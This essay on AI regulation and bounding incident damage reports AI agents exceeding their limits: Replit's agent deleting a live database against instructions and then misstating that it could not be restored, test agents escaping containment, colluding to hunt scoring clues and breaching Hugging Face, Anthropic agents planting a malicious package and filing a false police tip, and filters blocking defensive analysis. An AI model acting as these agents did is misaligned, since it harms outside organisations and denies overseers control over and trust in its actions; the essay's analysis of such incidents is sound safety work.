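AI companies are now asking for rules, as the nuclear manufacturers once did. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants common tests, independent assessments and compulsory incident reports, but only for the few laboratories that build the most capable systems. Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports state laws, including Illinois's audit law, SB 315. Rules that cover only the largest developers would spare start-ups, but they would also let those developers help write their own industry's standards. Lehane says a federal law should avoid entrenching the leading companies.

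Congress has not passed such a law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). As drafted, the act would threaten laws like the one in Illinois. A revised outline from one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

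Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for safety laws, though divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Members of Congress still had no consensus in early December on what a bill should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), even though 64 per cent of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast.

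For now, the main national arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws".

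On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then.

Formally, the accord resembles Responsible Care more than INPO, because a company that ignores it breaks no law and loses no insurance. The signatories are few, as the nuclear utilities were, and an AI disaster at one of them would probably damage the others. But they compete for the same customers, so each has more to lose by showing its rivals an unflattering audit. The accord sends auditors' findings to the company's own board, whereas a utility's chief executive had to hear INPO's findings in front of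 other chief executives. The closest equivalent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant is the possibility that the new Congress will pass a law.

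## Which AI deployments keep the damage of one incident bounded?

The accidents at Texas City and Three Mile Island involved machinery that could do enormous harm in one failure. Many AI products take much smaller actions, such as answering a question, drafting a letter or approving a small payment. Whether their failures stay small depends on how much harm each action can do, how quickly actions follow one another, and how soon somebody steps in.

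### Estimating the ceiling

A rough estimate of the most that one incident can cost is

*value at stake per action × actions per hour × hours until someone stops it × share of the loss that nobody can recover.*

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent that can approve refunds of up to $200 each and handles 300 an hour. Staff would stop it two hours after a fault began, and the shop would recover half the money. If every refund in those two hours were wrong, the shop would lose at most $200 × 300 × 2 × 0.5 = $60,000.

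Now suppose the shop has set no cap, the average refund is $2,000, and the fault begins on a Friday evening and runs for 48 hours. The loss is 2,000 × 300 × 48 × 0.5 = $14.4 million. This figure is only an estimate for a very bad weekend, because without a cap a single refund could be any size.

| Change to the first example | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $60,000 |
| Shop recovers nothing | $120,000 |
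| Average refund of $2,000 | $600,000 |
| Fault runs for 48 hours | $1.44m |
| Average refund of $2,000 and 48 hours | $14.4m |

Halving any of the four factors halves the loss, but some can vary much more than others. Going from half recovered to nothing recovered only doubles the loss, while the time until someone stops the agent can easily grow from two hours to two days. Time matters most here, both because it can vary so much and because the shop can't choose when it will notice a fault the way it chooses its refund cap. The recoverable share probably also falls the longer the fault lasts, because more customers will have spent their refunds.

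A less obvious fault can therefore do more damage. If the agent wrongly approved only one refund in twenty, it might take four weeks for anyone to notice. At $200 a refund, the shop would lose about $1 million even after recovering half the money, nearly 17 times as much as in the first example. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, a summary of a CNBC report, describes a real customer-service agent that granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews, but gives no figure for the loss.

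A loss of $14.4 million would close many online shops, but it is less than a day's revenue for an airline the size of Air Canada. People who can't estimate their losses may avoid the risk altogether. Researchers at T54, quoted by Fortune (2026), argue that users who cannot limit their potential losses will rationally give AI agents only low-risk tasks. If they are right, the damage from many existing deployments is bounded because cautious customers chose low-risk tasks, and we can infer little from their good record about what would happen if the same agents had more authority.

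### Chatbots that advise and serve customers

A chatbot that can only talk usually does harm when someone acts on what it says. Each reply affects one customer, and the company often has time to intervene before money or goods change hands. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer of a small UK business who reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80 per cent. The chatbot had no authority to offer discounts but produced a coupon code. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business cancelled.

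Cancelling the order limits the company's loss but disappoints the customer, and courts may not always allow it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business can be bound by the promises of someone it allows to appear to act for it. Even if the company must honor the orders, its loss is limited to roughly the value of those placed before someone withdraws the coupon.

Companies do revise these systems. In 2026 the retailer Who Gives A Crap took its AI support agent offline after it misled a customer, then found and fixed the cause (CX Foundation, 2026). The company was still deciding what role AI should have in customer support. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, changed course without a dramatic incident. Its chief executive told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of its customer service and that it would invest in human support (Fortune, 2025). A spokesperson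 said the company was still "very much" AI-first. An earlier Fortune article had attributed the reversal to complaints about the chatbot's hallucinations.

The rest of the market seems to learn less. In April 2026, two years after the Air Canada ruling, Facebook's support agent gave a customer an invented ticket number, according to CX Foundation. Companies have fixed their own chatbots, but the same kind of failure still happens elsewhere. Each failure has cost little enough for the companies to keep trying.

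The maximum damage is much higher when the chatbot gives advice on health or personal crises. A user can ask the same general chatbot about a refund and a drug overdose, and a wrong answer about the overdose may lead to a death, which cannot be reversed.

### Drafts and code that a person checks

If an AI system only drafts a letter or a piece of code, nothing happens until a person accepts it. The reviewer limits both the number of actions per hour and the share that are wrong. Suppose one draft in twenty contains a serious error, and a careful reviewer checks 20 drafts an hour and misses one in ten of the bad ones. On average, one bad draft gets through every ten hours. If the system produces 200 drafts an hour and the reviewer approves them all without reading, ten bad drafts get through every hour, a hundred times as many.

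In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The fine was small and the case was widely reported, yet courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. A lawyer rushing to finish a brief still has a reason to skip checking its citations.

Damage from coding assistants is also harder to bound if their permissions are wrong. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, recounts a Financial Times report that an engineer at Amazon's cloud business let its AI coding assistant, Kiro, try to fix a problem on its own in December 2025. Kiro's changes reportedly caused a 13-hour disruption to a system that customers use to examine their costs. Amazon replied that the cause was a wrongly configured access role, and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual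 change. On either account, something was wrong with the permissions, so it may have been partly luck that the disruption affected one cost system rather than the whole cloud.

Review also gives little information about what approved code can do later. A faulty line may produce a few bad invoices in a program that prints them, but it can cause an outage like CrowdStrike's in software on millions of computers. A coding assistant can therefore cause as much damage as the most dangerous program its users let it change, unless tests or staged releases catch the error first.

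### Recommendations and prices

A retailer's recommendation system makes many decisions, but each is worth very little. If it recommends umbrellas to people who want sandals, sales fall and the retailer can restore the previous version. The same calculation doesn't work for the disputed harms of social media, because people can't estimate how many hours it will take to stop a harm if they don't agree that it is happening.

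Pricing errors are easier to count, but a company has more reason to notice some than others. If a system charges $5 too little on 1,000 sales an hour, the company loses $120,000 a day and will probably see this in its accounts. If the system charges $5 too much and customers keep buying, the company gains the same amount, while each customer loses only $5 per purchase and has little reason to complain.

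Systems that decide how much to buy or produce can also turn a small error into a lot of unwanted stock. Virtuwise describes a drinks manufacturer whose system failed to recognise its products' new holiday labels and produced too many cans. The property website Zillow made a more expensive mistake when it bought homes using software that forecast their prices. In one quarter of 2021, it reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid too much. Zillow closed the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff, but its main business survived. Because each house was a separate purchase, managers had months to see the losses coming, but they stopped only after the losses had become very large.

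### Robotaxis

Robotaxis can injure people, but a single car can hit only so many. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Cruise later said that its car also hit her, misclassified the collision as a side impact, and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. She was seriously injured.

Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Fortune (2024). It also paid $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Together these payments came to about 0.1 per cent of the more than $10 billion in operating losses that Cruise had accumulated since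 General Motors (GM) bought control in 2016. GM could easily have covered the payments and continued operating Cruise.

Cruise's response to the crash did the company much more damage. The California DMV said it suspended Cruise's driverless permits mainly because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information, according to *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). A law firm hired by Cruise found no intention to deceive regulators and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise replaced its leaders, laid off about a quarter of its staff and never recovered its position.

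In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reports that GM cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Those reasons are believable because Cruise had earned less than $500 million in revenue in eight years. Ford had also closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, two years earlier because it expected no profit for years. The crash probably brought forward a decision that GM might have made anyway.

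Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept growing, and completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of an expected 58. The research behind such figures has passed peer review, but the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

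Waymo's repairs have not always worked. In 2025 it updated its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the violations the regulator is now examining happened after that update. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the 2026 recall came after some cars drove past ramp-closure signs into those zones. Waymo returned to freeways that summer, but its cars entered closed zones again.

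In November California barred Waymo from its freeways after the company's cars drove into closed lanes, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. The company had reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* explains that the state acted on near misses and that the cars kept operating on city streets. Waymo could therefore lose its freeway trips without losing the income and data it needs to fix the problem.

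The larger risk comes from software that every car shares. Waymo has nearly 3,000 cars. Suppose a bad update gave each of them a one in 1,000 chance every hour of a crash as serious as Cruise's, costing $10 million. The fleet would average three such crashes an hour, which would cost Waymo $60 million if it stopped the cars after two hours, or $1.44 billion after 48. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, could pay either sum. Somebody would surely stop the cars well before 48 hours, because serious crashes are hard to miss. A small robotaxi company might not survive even two hours of crashes.

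### How Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes

Human intervention limits the damage only if people can act quickly enough. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, did not stop its faulty order-routing software in time. The software was ordinary automation, not AI, so the case is evidence about how quickly damage can build up, not about how often AI makes mistakes.

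Knight's software split each large customer order into small ones and was supposed to stop when it had filled the original order. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician forgot to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new feature reused an old setting, which switched the abandoned code back on, and the check that should have stopped it once an order was filled no longer worked.

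The server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight put its loss at $440 million (Popper 2012), and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million.

Most of the factors in the formula look modest, but Knight still lost about $460 million because its software made roughly 1,500 trades a second. Each trade left an unwanted position of about $1,660 on average, and Knight recovered about 93 per cent of the total value when it closed the positions. Its staff stopped the software in less than an hour, much faster than the shop stopped its refund agent. If the losses built up evenly, the staff would have had to stop the software within about 45 seconds to keep the loss to $7.5 million.

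Knight had lost almost exactly that amount ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data for live prices. It survived this small failure and fixed the fault, but it missed most of what it could have learned because it did not ask whether other systems could also send faulty orders. The SEC wrote that Knight had limited its response to preventing "the exact problem at hand from recurring."

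Its systems also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the abandoned code that day, starting at 8:01 a.m., but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the software. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too.

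Customers and trading partners lost confidence in Knight within days, and the firm ran short of cash. Hirschman saw this danger in very fast exit. Investors rescued Knight with $400 million in return for a stake of up to 73 per cent, according to the Times Colonist. They could convert their stake at $1.50 a share, compared with a price of about $10 before the error, the Asset Securitization Report noted. *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (Arab News, 2012) reported that two large brokerages soon resumed sending orders. But *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012) found that trading on one of Knight's systems fell 44 per cent in August. Knight merged with Getco, one of its rescuers, the following July.

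The stock market absorbed the failure, though some other traders got worse prices because of it. Knight's existing shareholders lost most of their investment and control of the firm. Knight stayed in business only because other companies had money to spare and wanted to save it.

### When small harms add up

A widely used chatbot could do little damage in any one conversation and still do great harm in total. Lawsuits over mental health and defamation show two ways this might happen.

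In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbots on Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. Both families alleged that a chatbot had deepened their son's distress. After the lawsuits, OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s, but these changes came only after irreversible harm.

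Defamation claims have involved more varied errors. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not publish the claim, and a court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. If a chatbot invents an accusation against one person, that does not usually mean it will make the same claim about everyone else.

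Two deployments with the same expected loss can have very different worst cases. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a harm that costs the company $10,000. If the harms are independent, the company can expect about 100 claims totaling $1 million, and the total will rarely exceed $1.3 million. If instead one fault has a one in 1,000 chance of harming every user, the expected cost is still $1 million, but the company will most likely owe nothing and has a one in 1,000 chance of owing $1 billion.

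Many small harms therefore behave like one large incident when they have the same cause, the same company has to pay for them, and the damage builds up before anyone removes the cause. Knight's 4 million trades met all three conditions. One server's old code started them, and they cost Knight about $115 each.

Most defamation errors probably do not meet the first condition, so a company can usually pay for them one at a time and adjust its product. But if a court held developers liable for every false statement their chatbots had made, years of separate errors could lead to thousands of claims at once. The common cause of those claims would be the ruling rather than a software fault.

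Mental-health harms are more likely to share a cause, because one version of a chatbot may respond to many distressed users in the same harmful way. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and such a fault seriously harms one in 100 million of them each week. That is five people a week, in different places and with different histories, so no single family or doctor would see a pattern. If the company took six months to find the fault, 130 people would be harmed. At $10 million each, their claims would total $1.3 billion, which a large developer might be able to pay but a small maker of companion chatbots could not. If someone connected the first 20 cases after four weeks and the company fixed the fault at once, the other 110 people would not be harmed.

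## Which AI deployments do not?

An online shop can cap the refunds that its agent approves, and its staff can expect to notice a fault within hours or days. Other deployments lack such limits, usually for one or more of five reasons. An agent may have access to far more than its task requires. A developer may be testing a system in a laboratory, where it has no customers to lose. Many firms may depend on the same model or service. The system may help run an essential service, such as electricity, payments or health care. Finally, an attacker may choose what harm to cause.

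### Agents with broad credentials

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, including records on just over 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him he could not restore the data, but Replit's restore function worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

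Lemkin's agent had no equivalent of the shop's $200 cap on refunds. The most an agent can destroy in one action is whatever its login can reach, however small the task. Suppose a firm asks an agent to tidy a mailing list worth $500, and gives it a login that also opens customer records that would cost $2 million to rebuild. The firm could lose up to $2 million, though a manager who thinks only about the task would put the risk at $500. Because one command can delete everything, stepping in quickly makes little difference.

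Some of these failures are slow and hard to notice. TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes a case uncovered by NordLayer, a security company. An engineer asked a coding assistant to check some software changes, which required one access key. The file with that key also held live passwords and a key to the human-resources system, and the assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. A leaked password causes no financial loss until somebody misuses it, so the engineer's company could not have judged the size of this incident from its financial accounts.

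Security companies, which sell protection against such failures, report many of them. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports a Salt Security survey in which nearly half of security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. The share who had confirmed one must be smaller.

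In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, argues that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime during a back-and-forth chat. He thinks the risk rises dramatically when someone gives it a long, difficult task and walks away.

### Tests inside a laboratory

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sold to customers, and the other was a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

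OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, because many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among them.

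The attack was also unnecessary. In their messages, the agents assumed that a scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks with answers they had worked out days earlier.

OpenAI's report gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed |
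| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal software server | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect it at the time |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intrusion and cut off access |
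| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | An alarm led OpenAI to the link with Hugging Face, and it stopped the tests |

Knight Capital had made a similar mistake after its test-data error by fixing that particular fault and carrying on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

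The agents ran their own code on 41 of the production units that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they got from one of those units to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The reported loss was much smaller than this access would have allowed. According to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside specialists, but gave no figure for the cost.

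The market had few ways to correct this failure. Most of the attacking agents ran on the research model, which was never on sale, so no customer could stop buying it. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face paid for the clean-up, but OpenAI was its customer rather than the reverse. When OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach, on 17 July, it did so as a customer worried about its own data.

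Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A post on Schneier on Security questioned why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main US hacking law, and compared the breach to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped. If victims forgive the developer and prosecutors don't bring charges, the developer bears little of the harm.

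A laboratory test like this one reverses the gradual handover of responsibility that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because the system gets its hardest tasks and fewest safeguards before any customer has tried it. This order makes sense because it is better to discover a dangerous ability in a test than after a sale. OpenAI also learned a great deal and later halted work on the research model. But the limit on harm depends on keeping the system inside the laboratory, and containment has failed in the same way in other tests.

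- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.
- British government researchers recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in cyber tests that involved real outside systems, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*.
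- METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reports.

The problem continued in October, when the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task. They had to find the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Trajectory repeatedly told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of the case, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website on 20 October for administrators' credentials and private records. Epoch set up a hotline through which the agents could write to its staff, and a test page to see what they would do. In three hours, Epoch received 487 messages and 36,411 requests. When the researchers moved the experiment to a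 copy of the site, some agents went back to the real one. Trajectory said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

### One service beneath many firms

A widely used AI model could spread a fault to many firms at once, as CrowdStrike's update did. Switching to a rival might not help, because its product may run on the same model, and the buyer may have no way of knowing.

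Copies of one model also tend to act alike. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and over 90 per cent quickly joined in. About 95 per cent of all the agents in the attack ran on the research model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents had similar tasks and were messaging each other, which agents at separate firms would not normally do. Still, a firm should not assume its agent will behave well where a competitor's copy of the same model has just behaved badly.

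Many firms rely on Hugging Face. Developers download models and code from it, so a hidden change to a popular model could have spread to their products. The agents altered one of the company's private code repositories and proposed a change to its software, but the change never reached production. Anthropic's tests did cause a smaller spread. Its Mythos 5 model put a malicious package into PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. According to Anadolu Agency, the package ran on 15 systems, a number that depended on how many people happened to install it.

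The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. In these fully simulated tests, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that others install, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

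### Power, payments and health care

Older failures show how much damage one fault can do in a system people can't do without. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room, and a local failure grew into a blackout for about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Estimates of the US cost ran from $4 billion to $10 billion, and most of it fell on people other than the utility. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which handles about 15 billion American health transactions a year. Some clinics went weeks without payment, and small ones couldn't wait as long as it took to connect to another processor. Change's owner, UnitedHealth, put its own cost for the year at about $3.1 billion.

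Neither failure involved AI, but an AI agent that controlled such a system could do as much damage. Electricity customers can't switch suppliers during a blackout, and a hospital patient may never have heard of the company whose software failed.

In the AI incidents that companies have disclosed, agents have mostly got into such institutions' data rather than their equipment. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, ITPro reports. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

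The theft of medical records clearly does irreversible harm to the patient, because nobody can make a diagnosis private again once a stranger has read it. The company that lost the records can keep operating and redesign its product.

An agent can also disrupt a public service without breaking into anything. According to Cross, Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. A police tip line has to accept messages from strangers, so limiting the agent's logins would not have prevented the tip. The harm from a false tip falls on the police and anyone they wrongly suspect, and neither has a contract with Anthropic to cancel.

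### Harm chosen by an attacker

Accidents happen more or less at random, whereas an attacker looks for the most damaging weakness. Suppose an agent that makes payments has 1,000 hidden faults, of which 999 would cost $10,000 each and one would cost $50 million. An accident that sets off a fault at random costs about $60,000 on average, and ten accidents have a 99 per cent chance of all missing the $50 million fault. An attacker who studies the agent for a month may find and exploit that fault. Even a long record of small accidents is therefore weak evidence of how much damage an attacker could do.

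The attacker may not be a customer of anyone involved. He might hide instructions in an email that a firm's agent will read, or run a model that anyone can download. If he does pay for an AI service, he may be satisfied with it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The tool did much of what the group wanted, so the group had no reason to ask for a refund or switch to a rival. The victims could sue or complain, but they could not ask for a refund because the harm did not come from a product they had bought.

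OpenAI expects attackers to develop and deliberately use groups of agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. It calls this a credible near-term threat to companies and predicts that the attacks will be more sophisticated than the one in July. Its agents had spent several days looking for test clues, but criminals with the same access could have demanded a ransom.

Safeguards against attackers can also slow down defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The company had to use GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The analysis still took hours instead of the usual days, but a firm with no such model ready would have lost time while the attacker kept working.

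### Was the damage small by design or by luck?

Lemkin recovered his database, Hugging Face's public models were intact, and Anthropic's package ran on only 15 systems. This record is reassuring if safeguards kept the damage small, but much less so if the agents could have done far more harm and happened not to.

OpenAI's report supports the first reading for the products it sells. The agents in July ran without the protections that customers' versions have. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI repeated the test with its customer software and instructions, and found that the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. Hugging Face's defences also partly worked, since its monitoring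 found the intrusion and its staff closed the way in.

The agents themselves showed some restraint. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that one agent wrote in its reasoning that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, called this a huge ethical risk, and did neither. If OpenAI's training produced that caution, it counts as a kind of designed safeguard.

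METR's other findings point towards luck. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once. All eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. METR does not know why the agents stopped, but thinks an outside process probably ended them, since they had not discussed running out of time. Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until 13 July, when activity had already fallen sharply. Nobody has shown that a safeguard ended the busiest phase of the attack.

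The restraint was also unreliable. METR found that agents often recognised the attack was outside their task, but that ethical hesitation very rarely limited what they did. The agent that declined to delete machines kept using credentials it had no right to. The agents were looking for information about scoring, so destroying Hugging Face's machines would not have helped them. A different task might have given them a reason to do it.

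Even OpenAI's discovery of its own role was partly luck. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off an alarm. That attack was separate from the events that led to Hugging Face, but staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection, although Hugging Face had also found traces of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

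The evidence suggests that the damage at Hugging Face stayed small mainly because of luck. Its staff cut off access, but only after the agents had been able to do serious damage for more than a day. OpenAI's experiments provide evidence about how often its products would attack, not about how bad an attack would be. A hundredfold reduction in attacks would turn 700 attacking agents into about seven, but in July one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its tests, and a popular product may run millions, which could cancel out much of the reduction.

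METR's evidence is also limited. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the records. They warned that the model's account of the agents might be too charitable. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well the safeguards worked and whether the agents would have caused more harm in other circumstances, so METR could not determine whether design or luck limited the damage.

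Replit had deliberately built a restore function, but Lemkin used it only because he ignored what the agent had told him.

More cases would help, but the public accounts are late and incomplete. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger by the AI security company Manifold Security. It lists 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. Even if all 59 had been minor, the rule of three would allow a chance of up to about 5 per cent that the next one would be serious. The true number of incidents may be far higher. ITPro reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking into breaches by their own agents, and that these breaches could number in the tens of thousands.

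Companies also revise their reports of incidents as they investigate. OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which defends such corrections as long as companies date them and make them openly. In Manifold's ledger, the median delay before disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 per cent of the incidents came with a full explanation of the root cause. For the rest, customers and rival developers have little chance of telling whether a safeguard worked or an agent happened to stop.

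## What do incident databases show about severity?

Manifold Security's ledger lists 59 rogue-agent incidents. Three larger public databases cover AI incidents of every type. They rely mainly on news reports and grade harm with labels or short scales. If they recorded what each incident cost in money, we could estimate how often to expect a very large one.

### What each database counts

The AI Incident Database (AIID) records alleged harms and near misses that involve an AI system. Volunteers submit news articles, legal filings and social media posts, and human editors group them into incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents and that 123 named contributors had sent 84 per cent of the submissions. The record therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people reads.

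The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects news articles. Language models sort groups of articles into incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. A near miss can therefore be an incident in the AIID but only a hazard in the OECD monitor. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

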